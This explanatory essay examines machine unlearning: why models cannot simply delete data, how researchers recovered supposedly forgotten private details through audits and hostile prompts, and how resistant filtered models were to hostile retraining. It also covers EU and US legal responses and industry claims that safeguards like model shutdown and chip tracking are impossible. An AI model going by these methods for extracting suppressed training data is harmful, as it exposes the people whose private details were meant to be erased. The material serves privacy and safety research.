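The only sure way to remove data from a trained model is to retrain it without that data, which usually costs too much to do for every deletion request. Cheaper machine unlearning methods make a model less likely to reveal what it learned, but researchers have often recovered the supposedly forgotten information. Even a model that never saw the data may produce something similar. Regulators and courts have also differed widely on what models store. In 2024 a German data protection authority concluded that language models store no personal data, which would leave none in them to erase. In 2025 a German court found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics.

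### Why a model is not a database

A database keeps each record in a known place, so a company can erase a customer's address without changing the other records. A language model has no such place for the address. During training, software measures how badly the model predicts each token of a text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. One person's address may change a vast number of weights by tiny amounts, and later texts change the same weights again. Nobody can then look up how much of each weight came from the address.

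*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by Hamburg's data protection authority, gives the example of the name "Mia Müller", which a model handles as four tokens: "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model's weights make "ller" likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts, but they don't store the name as text. The model may still be able to reproduce a sentence about Mia Müller from its training data if the weights make each token likely enough in turn, which is called memorisation. A company that deletes the original document may therefore still have a model that can reproduce it.

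### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning produces a model that the deleted data did not influence. The simplest method is to remove the data from the training set and retrain from scratch. A developer can also plan for deletions by dividing the training set into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. To delete a record, the developer then retrains only the model whose training data included it, which takes about a twentieth of the work. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that developers can't apply such methods to a model already trained in the ordinary way, and that the methods are still very expensive for generative AI.

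Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights so that the result resembles a retrained model. Because training involves chance, such as the order in which the model sees its examples, the same data can produce many different models. The formal definition therefore compares probabilities. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the full training data, *F* the data to forget and *U* the unlearning procedure. For every set *S* of possible models:

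Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *F*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*A*(*D* without *F*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. *ε* and *δ* set how much difference the definition allows. If both are zero, nobody could tell the unlearned model from one that never saw the data. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is zero, any outcome is at most about 11% more likely under one procedure than under the other.

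Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind mostly for simpler models, such as those that sort items into fixed categories. The proofs rest on mathematical assumptions that real systems may not meet. Most methods for language models have no such guarantee, so the evidence that they work comes from tests.

### Three things people call unlearning

The word "unlearning" now covers operations that leave very different things behind.

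| Operation | What the developer changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Removing data | The training data, followed by full or partial retraining | Whatever the model can work out from the other data |
| Suppressing knowledge | The weights, to make certain answers less likely | Possibly the information itself, in a less accessible form |
| Filtering outputs | The software around the model, which blocks certain requests or answers | The original model, unchanged |

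A typical suppression method trains the model to do worse on the material it should forget, while using a sample of other material to preserve its general abilities. If the developer takes this training too far, the model also loses knowledge it should keep.

Filters are cheaper, but a filter has to recognise what it should block, so a company may need to keep the information that someone wants deleted. Bogen and colleagues compare this to a tool Facebook used to try to stop the spread of intimate images shared without consent. Users were asked to upload the pictures so that the company could recognise and remove them.

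### Why similar outputs can continue

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers who published a version of their work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, argue that unlearning cannot guarantee what lawmakers want from it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model has no separate records to find and delete, so removing data means training a new model without them.
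2. Developers can remove only items that they can identify in the training data. "Spiderman" is not one item but a pattern that a model learns from many pictures.
3. Models generalise, which means they combine what they have learned into new content. They can therefore produce something that resembles an item they never saw.
4. Removing data therefore doesn't guarantee that similar outputs will stop.
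5. Suppression and filtering act on outputs more directly, but they may leave the information in the model. They also can't anticipate every request, or every use that people make of an answer.
6. Neither approach alone can therefore guarantee both that the data have gone and that the model will never produce anything like them.

The image generator CommonCanvas illustrates the fourth step. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so the training data contained no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey because the data included people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. Similarly, a model that never saw a patient's health records might still infer an illness from details in the prompt and from what it learned about similar patients.

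One counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee, so the fourth step holds, but it doesn't follow that removal usually fails. The developers of CommonCanvas could have excluded the holiday photographs too, though they would have lost many harmless pictures. How well removal works also depends on the kind of information. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that nobody can infer one person's social insurance number from another's. A model might produce the right nine digits by chance, but nothing would link them to the right person. Removing every copy of such a number and retraining is therefore close to a complete remedy.

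Bogen and colleagues also expect little improvement in unlearning methods soon, but the argument above does not establish this forecast.

### What researchers have recovered

Hu and colleagues tested whether five published unlearning methods erase private information or only hide it. They invented 400 people, gave each a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a language model to memorise the details. They then applied the methods to some of the data and audited the results with full access to the model. After one method, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the researchers still recovered up to 97% of the postcodes it was meant to forget.

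The researchers propose measuring the error in the model's answers twice, once with ordinary questions (*α*) and once under audit (*β*). The difference, *α* − *β*, measures how much information the method hid without removing it. If every ordinary answer were wrong but only 3% were wrong under audit, the difference would be 97 percentage points. A large difference proves that the information is still in the model, but a small one doesn't prove that it is gone, because a better auditor might recover more.

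The highest result, 97%, required access that anyone who downloads an open-weight model has, but users of a hosted chatbot don't. Results also depend on the test used. A recovery technique that had worked on general knowledge in earlier research barely worked on these private details, so a regulator who relied on it alone would have wrongly concluded that the deletion methods had succeeded.

Recovering information that a model was meant to forget doesn't always require access to its weights. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a high score on a standard unlearning benchmark can create a false sense of security, because the benchmark uses straightforward questions and doesn't test whether hostile prompts can recover the information.

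The test data can also mislead. Hu and colleagues used invented facts that the model had learned in a separate round of training. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice, which is common in tests of models that handle both images and text, because real deletion requests concern knowledge from the original training. They also found that unlearning methods often fail to generalise, so a model may appear to have forgotten a concept when it has forgotten only the examples used for unlearning.

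Deleting information from the model may also not be enough. A chatbot that has unlearned an address could still find it in saved notes or through a web search. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) concluded in their review, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that tests of the model alone can't show that information has been removed from such external sources or that it won't return after a later update.

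### Filtering the data before training

Developers can avoid some of these problems by keeping unwanted material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with texts related to biological threats. A keyword list picked out suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter a classifier then decided which to exclude. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and found no loss of unrelated abilities.

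The study tested whether the knowledge would return by training the filtered models on another 300 million tokens of text about the excluded subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as models whose safeguards were added after initial training. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. No defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied information.

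*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It also withstood hostile retraining ten times better than a leading unlearning method.

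Encouragingly, the effect grew with model size, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion, about 1,500 times as many. Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights of the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the new model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The two models share a base and differ mainly in their later training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The filtering apparently affected only that later stage, so the small drop is weak evidence about filtering from the start.

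Filtering training data suits whole subjects that a developer knows in advance to exclude. If a deletion request arrives after training, filtering can satisfy it only in the next model.

### What European regulators assumed

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to have organisations erase their personal data, with some exceptions. Unlearning researchers often assume that this right covers trained models as well as stored records, but this is unsettled. If it does, the right depends on companies being able to remove one person's data from a model. They can do this in principle by retraining the model without that data, but hardly fast enough to meet the deadlines in deletion laws. California's privacy law, for example, gives businesses 45 days to respond to a request, extendable to 90.

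Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data. On this view, people can demand the erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not of anything in the model, and a company may lawfully use a model that another company trained unlawfully on personal data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Denmark's authority also holds that models contain no personal data, but argues that memorised data could make the model itself personal data.

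The Hamburg data protection authority (DPA) mainly argues that a model contains only fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them. This describes the storage correctly, but it doesn't follow that the model holds no personal data. A text file is also stored as numbers, and it can hold personal data because software turns the numbers back into sentences. The DPA objects that no key can restore the full training data from a model, as a key can with an encrypted file. But a person's privacy can depend on whether someone can recover one record, even if the rest is lost.

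The DPA also argues that extracting training data may require disproportionate effort. That matters because EU case law treats data as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means without such effort. This part of the argument is stronger, but the effort required can fall. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books* (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books and found that models memorise parts of some books but not others. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) obtained long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models. These experiments refute the DPA's claim that models retain only general patterns, though they don't show that an ordinary person's details are easy to extract.

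The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It said personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so authorities must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data, or of obtaining them through queries, is "insignificant" for every person whose data went into it. Authorities must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The law firm VISCHER similarly argues in *Language models with and without personal data* that the answer depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter the prompt that identifies a person.

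The EDPB's technical claim fits the evidence, since some models reveal training data and others may not. Its standard is harder to apply because the EDPB gives no number for "insignificant". Companies also have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but anonymizes it before use, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation unless that operation processes other personal data. The EDPB says a mere assertion of anonymity is not enough. The postcode experiment supports this position, since it shows that a model that answers with nonsense may still contain the data.

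The EDPB mentions methods that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" as additional safeguards, but it does not assume that unlearning works. When a developer has used data unlawfully, authorities can order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. They may consider technical and financial feasibility when deciding whether such an order is proportionate.

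### American orders to delete models

The FTC has avoided the need for unlearning by ordering companies to delete entire models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. In 2019 it ordered the deletion of any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from Facebook data that Cambridge Analytica had collected illegally, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). In 2021 it gave the photo company Everalbum 90 days to destroy models developed with improperly obtained user data. Later orders covered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the location-data company X-Mode and the software company Avast, according to the law firm Locke Lord (2024).

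These orders rest on the claim that a model keeps some of the value of its training data after the company deletes the data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement on the Everalbum case criticising earlier decisions that let companies keep technologies which "derive much of their value from ill-gotten data". The claim is sound, and deleting every copy of a model removes what it learned. But deletion can be out of proportion to the violation, because "in part", read literally, could cover a model in which the unlawful data made up one millionth of the total. Replacing a small facial-recognition model may be affordable, but few companies could easily replace a leading language model.

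The FTC may now be using the remedy less. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that a 2026 settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas required no deletion. The facial-recognition company Clarifai, which had received about three million OkCupid photos in 2014, nevertheless deleted them and the models trained on them. It certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. A company's certification is weaker evidence than an inspection, but it makes clear what the company has promised to delete.

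### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that copyright law did not permit OpenAI to store the lyrics in its models' parameters or reproduce them in answers (CMS, *GEMA vs. OpenAI*). The court granted GEMA's main claims, including an injunction and damages. It dismissed a claim about the false attribution of altered lyrics, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

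The ruling rests on the claim that the models had memorised these particular lyrics. GEMA argued that simple requests produced large parts of them word for word. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%". Coincidence can't explain long verbatim passages, because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. If a model gives each token of a 100-token verse a probability of 98%, it will produce the whole verse about 13% of the time (0.98^100). At 50% per token, the chance is less than one in 10^30.

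The technical claim holds for the nine lyrics, but this doesn't show that it holds for everything in the training data, because models memorise some works and not others, and well-known lyrics appear on many websites. The ruling also weakens Hamburg's suggestion that reproduction typically requires a targeted attack, at least for famous texts. Whether memorised text counts as a copy in law is a separate question. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* notes that a British court had ruled very differently only days earlier.

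According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, the court acknowledged that removing the lyrics would be difficult but still made providers responsible for preventing further infringements. Bird & Bird suggests filters, licences or retraining for future versions. A filter would not fully solve the problem, because the lyrics would remain in the model's parameters, and the court held that storing them there was also unlawful. A licence could cover both the storage and the answers without unlearning. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory points to a pending case before the EU's Court of Justice, C-250/25, that could clarify related questions of EU law.

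### When imperfect unlearning is enough

A method that can't guarantee deletion may still be a reasonable legal remedy. Bogen and colleagues suggest that judges and regulators could ask whether a company made its best efforts, rather than seek massive fines if a model still produces something close to the deleted data. Search engines offer a precedent. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that Google should hide certain results about a person in its EU versions, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying information. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop repeating an old home address would similarly benefit greatly from a filter that blocks nearly every such answer.

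The case for suppression is weaker if the company should never have used the data. A filter does little for a person who never agreed to the training, and it lets the company keep whatever value the data added. In such cases, a regulator could require the company to delete the data from its training collection immediately and leave it out of the next model. Handling many requests in one retraining run would cost much less than retraining for each person.

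A company that only suppresses information should not claim to have deleted it. A regulator would also need to specify whose attempts to extract the information the suppression must block. Protection against ordinary users may be enough for a hosted chatbot, where the provider can watch for leaks and improve its filters. Users of an open-weight model can leave out the filters and train the model further.

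## How well have claims that a safeguard is impossible held up?

Companies often tell lawmakers that nobody could comply with a proposed rule, and sometimes they are right. OpenAI told British legislators that leading AI models need copyrighted material. Small models trained on openly licensed text have since weakened that claim without refuting it. Developers of open-weight models correctly argued that they could not shut down copies other people had downloaded, and California narrowed its bill. The American chip industry called a plan to track exported chips "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but by November Nvidia was telling some customers that they would have to use its location software.

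### Four meanings of "impossible"

Someone who calls a safeguard impossible may mean that a theorem or a law of physics rules it out, that nobody has done it, that it costs too much, or that it would end a business model. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Meaning | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem or a law of physics forbids it | A proof whose assumptions hold for the task in the law | An error in the proof, or an assumption that fails in practice |
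| Nobody has done it | Serious attempts that failed, and a search for any that worked | One working example under the stated conditions |
| It costs too much | Itemised costs, compared with the benefits | A cheaper method, or a competitor that bears the cost |
| It would end a business model | Proof that the product cannot exist in a form that complies | A company that complies and sells something similar |

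A valid proof stays valid, but it covers only the task it describes, as with Zhang and colleagues' watermark theorem. A claim that nobody has done something can become false at any time, as American car makers found after saying they could not meet the exhaust limits that led to the catalytic converter. How well such a claim supports impossibility also depends on how hard anyone has tried. If the only companies able to build a safeguard have no reason to build it, the lack of a working example is weak evidence that it can't be built.

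Claims that a safeguard is too expensive or does too much harm need figures, which the company making the claim usually holds. Retraining a language model for every deletion request is possible, so the real objection is the price. The harm can be to quality, as with text watermarks, which some critics expected to make a model's writing worse.

A company can be right that a law is incompatible with its business model without that being a reason to reject the law, because legislators may want the business to change. A company that calls such a law "impossible" is presenting a policy choice as a technical fact.

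### Training a leading model without copyrighted material

OpenAI told the House of Lords communications and digital committee in written evidence that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials" (World IP Review, *OpenAI*, January 2024). It reasoned that copyright covers almost every kind of human expression, including blog posts, photographs, scraps of software code and government documents. Techopedia, citing The Telegraph, described the submission as an attempt to change British copyright law. OpenAI had a strong interest in persuading the committee, because a committee that believed the claim would have to choose between permitting such training and doing without leading models.

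Taken literally, the sentence means that developers need works that are under copyright. It can also mean that nobody can train a leading model only on works that are out of copyright or whose owners have agreed. The second claim matters because the legal dispute is about permission. The first is probably true but matters little, because most openly licensed text is also under copyright, and its owners have given everyone permission in advance.

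*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) tested a version of that stronger claim. The researchers collected eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text and trained two seven-billion-parameter language models on it, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T. These performed about as well as models of the same size trained on a similar amount of unlicensed text, such as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2.

This refutes any claim that a useful language model requires text taken without permission. It also suggests that, for the same number of training tokens, openly licensed text is not much worse than text copied from the web at large. But it doesn't refute OpenAI's claim about *leading* models, because the Llama models in the comparison date from 2023 and were far from the strongest even then. Kimi K3, the open-weight model from Moonshot, has 400 times as many parameters as Comma.

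The main obstacle seems to be the amount of text. At about four bytes per token, the Common Pile's eight terabytes come to roughly two trillion tokens before filtering. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. The Common Pile researchers say that progress depends on collecting more openly licensed text.

Licensing could supply some of the rest. James Smith, the head of the start-up Human Native AI, told a UK Parliament committee that his company was trying to help AI developers license more of the data they use. He too had an interest, since he hoped to profit from those deals. But if developers can buy the missing text, the objection is about cost, and OpenAI would need to show what the licences would cost and why it could not pay.

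In January 2024, it was therefore plausible that no one had trained a leading model only on text used with permission, but OpenAI claimed that no one could. The lack of such a model is also weaker evidence for that claim than it looks, because few companies can afford to train one, and they had little reason to limit themselves while they could use other text for free.

In December 2024 the British government proposed letting developers train on published works unless the owner objected, which would have suited OpenAI. Many other companies had lobbied for a similar change, so OpenAI's evidence alone doesn't explain the proposal. Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025 without such an exception, leaving the matter unsettled in British law.

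### Shutting down an open-weight model

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was meant to stop AI from causing mass casualties or cyberattacks with damage above $500 million. According to SC Magazine, it covered only models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The bill's text required that, before training such a model, a developer be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown."

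The dispute was about which copies the developer had to be able to shut down. An early version defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, and all copies and derivatives of it, on all computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Since "a person" could be anyone, a developer might have had to stop copies that strangers had downloaded. A commentary in Tech Policy Press noted that people had downloaded Meta's open Llama 3 model more than eight million times in a month, and argued that no developer could take back files held by millions of people.

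The technical argument was sound. A developer cannot reach a file on someone else's disconnected computer. Anyone with the weights could also run them with software that ignored a built-in off switch, just as they can skip a watermarking step. Developers of open models had an obvious interest in making this argument, but anyone can check it without relying on them.

Still, a company could have met even the broadest version of the duty by keeping its weights private and running the model on its own computers. The duty was impossible only for companies that published their weights, so it would have effectively banned publishing the most expensive models. Legislators might have had reasons to want such a ban, but they should have debated it openly rather than impose it through the definition of "shutdown".

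They narrowed the definition instead. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi quotes the change, which replaced "a person" with "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". He had already believed that the bill meant this. The California Assembly's privacy committee wrote that developers had to be able to shut down only models "they themselves control", and Brookings described the duty the same way. Under a further change, anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to adapt an existing model would have no obligations under the bill, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

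The amendment made the duty feasible, but it also removed the protection where people might need it most. If an open-weight model turned out to be dangerous, the developer would have to stop only its own copies, and everyone else's would keep running.

Some critics then made a different claim. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* argued that the bill's liability rules would make open models "challenging, if not impossible" at the future frontier of AI. This forecast that legal risk would end a business model needed evidence about how courts would apply the rules and whether insurers would cover the risk, and download counts couldn't provide that evidence.

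Nobody could test the forecast, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said he vetoed it because it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. He did not say the shutdown duty was impossible, so the veto does not support that claim.

California's next bill on the subject, SB 53, avoided the problem. In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee amended it so that developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. A developer that lacked this ability could comply by saying so.

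### Finding out where a chip is

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but buyers in other countries can send them on to China. In March 2026, federal prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to verify where their chips are.

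Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed chips. He was also promoting the bill, but independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with him. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, questioned whether there was a problem to solve, telling journalists there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling the company's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

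#### How location checks work

One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. If *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds, then:

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 200 × *t* ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server within one millisecond is therefore no more than about 100 kilometres from it. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make the signal travel much faster, so the physical limit helps the inspector.

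The inspector also has to know which chip answered. The chip can prove its identity by signing its reply with a secret key, but a smuggler who extracted the key could leave another device in Malaysia to answer in its place. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location. It also cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the timing method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

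That is usually accurate enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The method also cannot show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia would pass the check.

#### The industry's objections

On 31 July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the security of its H20 chips. According to Fortune (2025), they cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors or kill switches. 3DTested reported that it also urged American lawmakers to drop plans for tracking or disabling features in hardware, which it called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia had sales to protect in China, where it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in a single quarter of 2026,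 even after export limits tightened.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The trade group, to which Nvidia belongs, also called the features costly and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips. The statement combined three meanings of "impossible": unproven, too expensive, and bad for business. In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations, including the SIA, asked Congress to have experts from industry and from NIST, the US standards agency, evaluate the methods before requiring any of them. This was a stronger argument, because such an evaluation could settle whether the mechanisms were feasible.

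Six other companies signed a letter supporting the bill and rejected the chip industry's argument that it would hurt American sales abroad. The loss of trust remains a reasonable concern, since Beijing's reaction shows that a foreign government may object even to a capability that Nvidia says its chips don't have. That concern is a reason to limit what the technology can do, but it doesn't show that the technology won't work.

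#### What the bill required

A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee required location checks using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act became law. Feasibility qualifiers don't usually fix a date. Companies would not have to invent anything, so the claim that the bill required something infeasible was weak from the start. But read literally, the wording also doesn't require companies to adopt better methods that appear later.

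CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the draft put off more invasive measures, such as reducing a chip's performance, until after a feasibility study. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill also gave exporters options that didn't rely on signals from the chip, including inspections of data centres and statements from the companies that run them. An objection to "on-chip mechanisms" doesn't apply to an inspection that checks serial numbers against a list.

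Supporters overstated their case too. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the bill as *requiring* them.

#### What happened next

Evidence that the checks could work accumulated during 2026. In May, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary supporting the bill, reported that developers had demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100 chips. In November, Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the bill's requirements. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm his account, so the remark is only weak evidence.

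Nvidia's own product is much stronger evidence. The company announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, three months before its trade group called tracking potentially infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool to verify their chips' locations for government audits. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications, much like the timing method.

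Fleet Intelligence shows that a large company can run location checks on many chips whose owners cooperate, but not that the checks stop smuggling. A smuggler won't run the software willingly, so the useful warning may be that a chip fails to report when it should, and someone would then have to investigate. The signed reports work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to customers who refuse.

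Huang no longer denied the problem when he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he believed that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). This claim is more defensible than the SIA's because it accepts that the tool works and concerns its limits.

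In early December, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December to attach the act to the annual defence bill. That version would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The industry's feasibility claim had not stopped the bill, though Congress had left companies a way to comply without tracking signals.

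### When the sceptics were right

Claims of impossibility from people other than open-weight developers have also held up. Zhang and colleagues were right that no watermark can defeat every attacker who meets their two assumptions, and California ignored limits of this kind when it demanded "permanent" marks. OpenAI was right that nobody can reliably detect *all* AI-written text. Bogen and colleagues were right that removing data from a model cannot guarantee that similar outputs will stop.

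All these claims concerned absolute duties, which had to cover every copy, every attacker, every text or every similar output. An argument from principle or a single counterexample could therefore support them, without tests of every product. They did not rule out more modest duties, such as shutting down the copies a developer controls or marking images so that the mark survives a stated list of edits.

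The same reasoning applies to private messages. Even a perfectly accurate scanner cannot report an encrypted message to a third party and still keep the contents between sender and recipient.

Sceptics can also be right about timing without having proof. In 2021, Congress initially allowed three years for a rule on drunk-driving detection, and anyone who doubted then that the technology would be ready in time was right. A carmaker could fairly have said so, but could not fairly have claimed that the technology would never be ready.

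## How did official assessments of car emissions and lie detectors turn out?

In the 1970s, the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that car makers could, under certain conditions, meet strict new exhaust limits by 1975. Catalytic converters arrived that year, but repeated delays put off the full limits until the 1980s, so the Academy's conclusion was never fully tested. Reviews of lie detectors in 1983 and 2003 found too little evidence to justify using them to screen employees for spies. After the second review, the Department of Energy sharply cut its testing, while the Pentagon later expanded its own.

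### The 1970 limits and the escape hatch

Until 1970, federal exhaust limits could be no stricter than existing technology could meet, so car makers had little reason to improve it. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the four largest manufacturers of conspiring to delay emission controls, according to Judge Leventhal's federal appeals court ruling in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The manufacturers settled the case.

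Congress then adopted a technology-forcing standard. Under the Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970, cars from the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mainly unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone this by one year, but only if four conditions held:

- The delay was essential to the public interest.
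- The manufacturer had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
- The manufacturer had shown that effective technology was not available in time.
- Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information indicated that the technology was available.

The fourth condition gave an independent feasibility assessment legal force, because a clear finding that the technology was available would rule out a delay.

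### The first refusal

The Academy reported in January 1972 that the necessary technology was "not available at this time". It added that the larger manufacturers might still succeed by 1975 if the rules let them replace the catalyst during testing and average the results from different cars, and if drivers could buy fuel with very little lead, which ruins catalysts.

Five manufacturers asked for a delay that spring. The EPA had results from 500 test cars, only one of which had met both limits. None had run for 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to comply. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, nevertheless refused the delay in May 1972, relying on a prediction by his staff:

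emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

A factor above 1 means that a car's emissions rise with age, and a factor below 1 means that they fall. The EPA used 0.80 for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, and the Academy used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles by the EPA's factor and 0.75 grams by the Academy's. The limit was 0.41 grams, so the choice of factor would determine whether the car passed.

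The prediction for General Motors was even weaker. The company had done little testing of the type of catalyst the EPA preferred, so the staff started with the exhaust of a GM car with no converter and assumed the catalyst would clean it as well as it cleaned a Ford's.

### How the court weighed two kinds of error

Four of the manufacturers sued, and the appeals court ruled on 10 February 1973. Judge Leventhal rejected their argument that "available" technology had to exist already, since engineers could keep improving a design during the two years before production. But he divided the burden of proof. The manufacturers held the test data, so they had to show that they probably couldn't comply, and they had, because almost every real car had failed. The EPA could answer with a prediction if it showed that its method was reliable. Its staff had assumed one change of catalyst, but had not explained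 why emissions would fall as a car aged or estimated their margin of error.

The court decided how much proof to require by considering which mistake would do more harm. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued for refusing the delay because the agency could relax the limits later if the refusal proved wrong, but could not undo a mistaken delay once companies had relied on it.

Leventhal thought a late correction would do serious damage. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and cleaner engines tended to perform worse. If Ford prepared its factories for the strict limits and the EPA then relaxed them to rescue a slower rival, Ford would be at a disadvantage because it had prepared. Failure to meet the limits could also threaten employment, since about one American job in seven depended on car production. The Academy expected a one-year delay to have only a small effect on total emissions,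 because 1974 models already emitted 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. The court concluded that wrongly refusing the delay was riskier than wrongly granting it.

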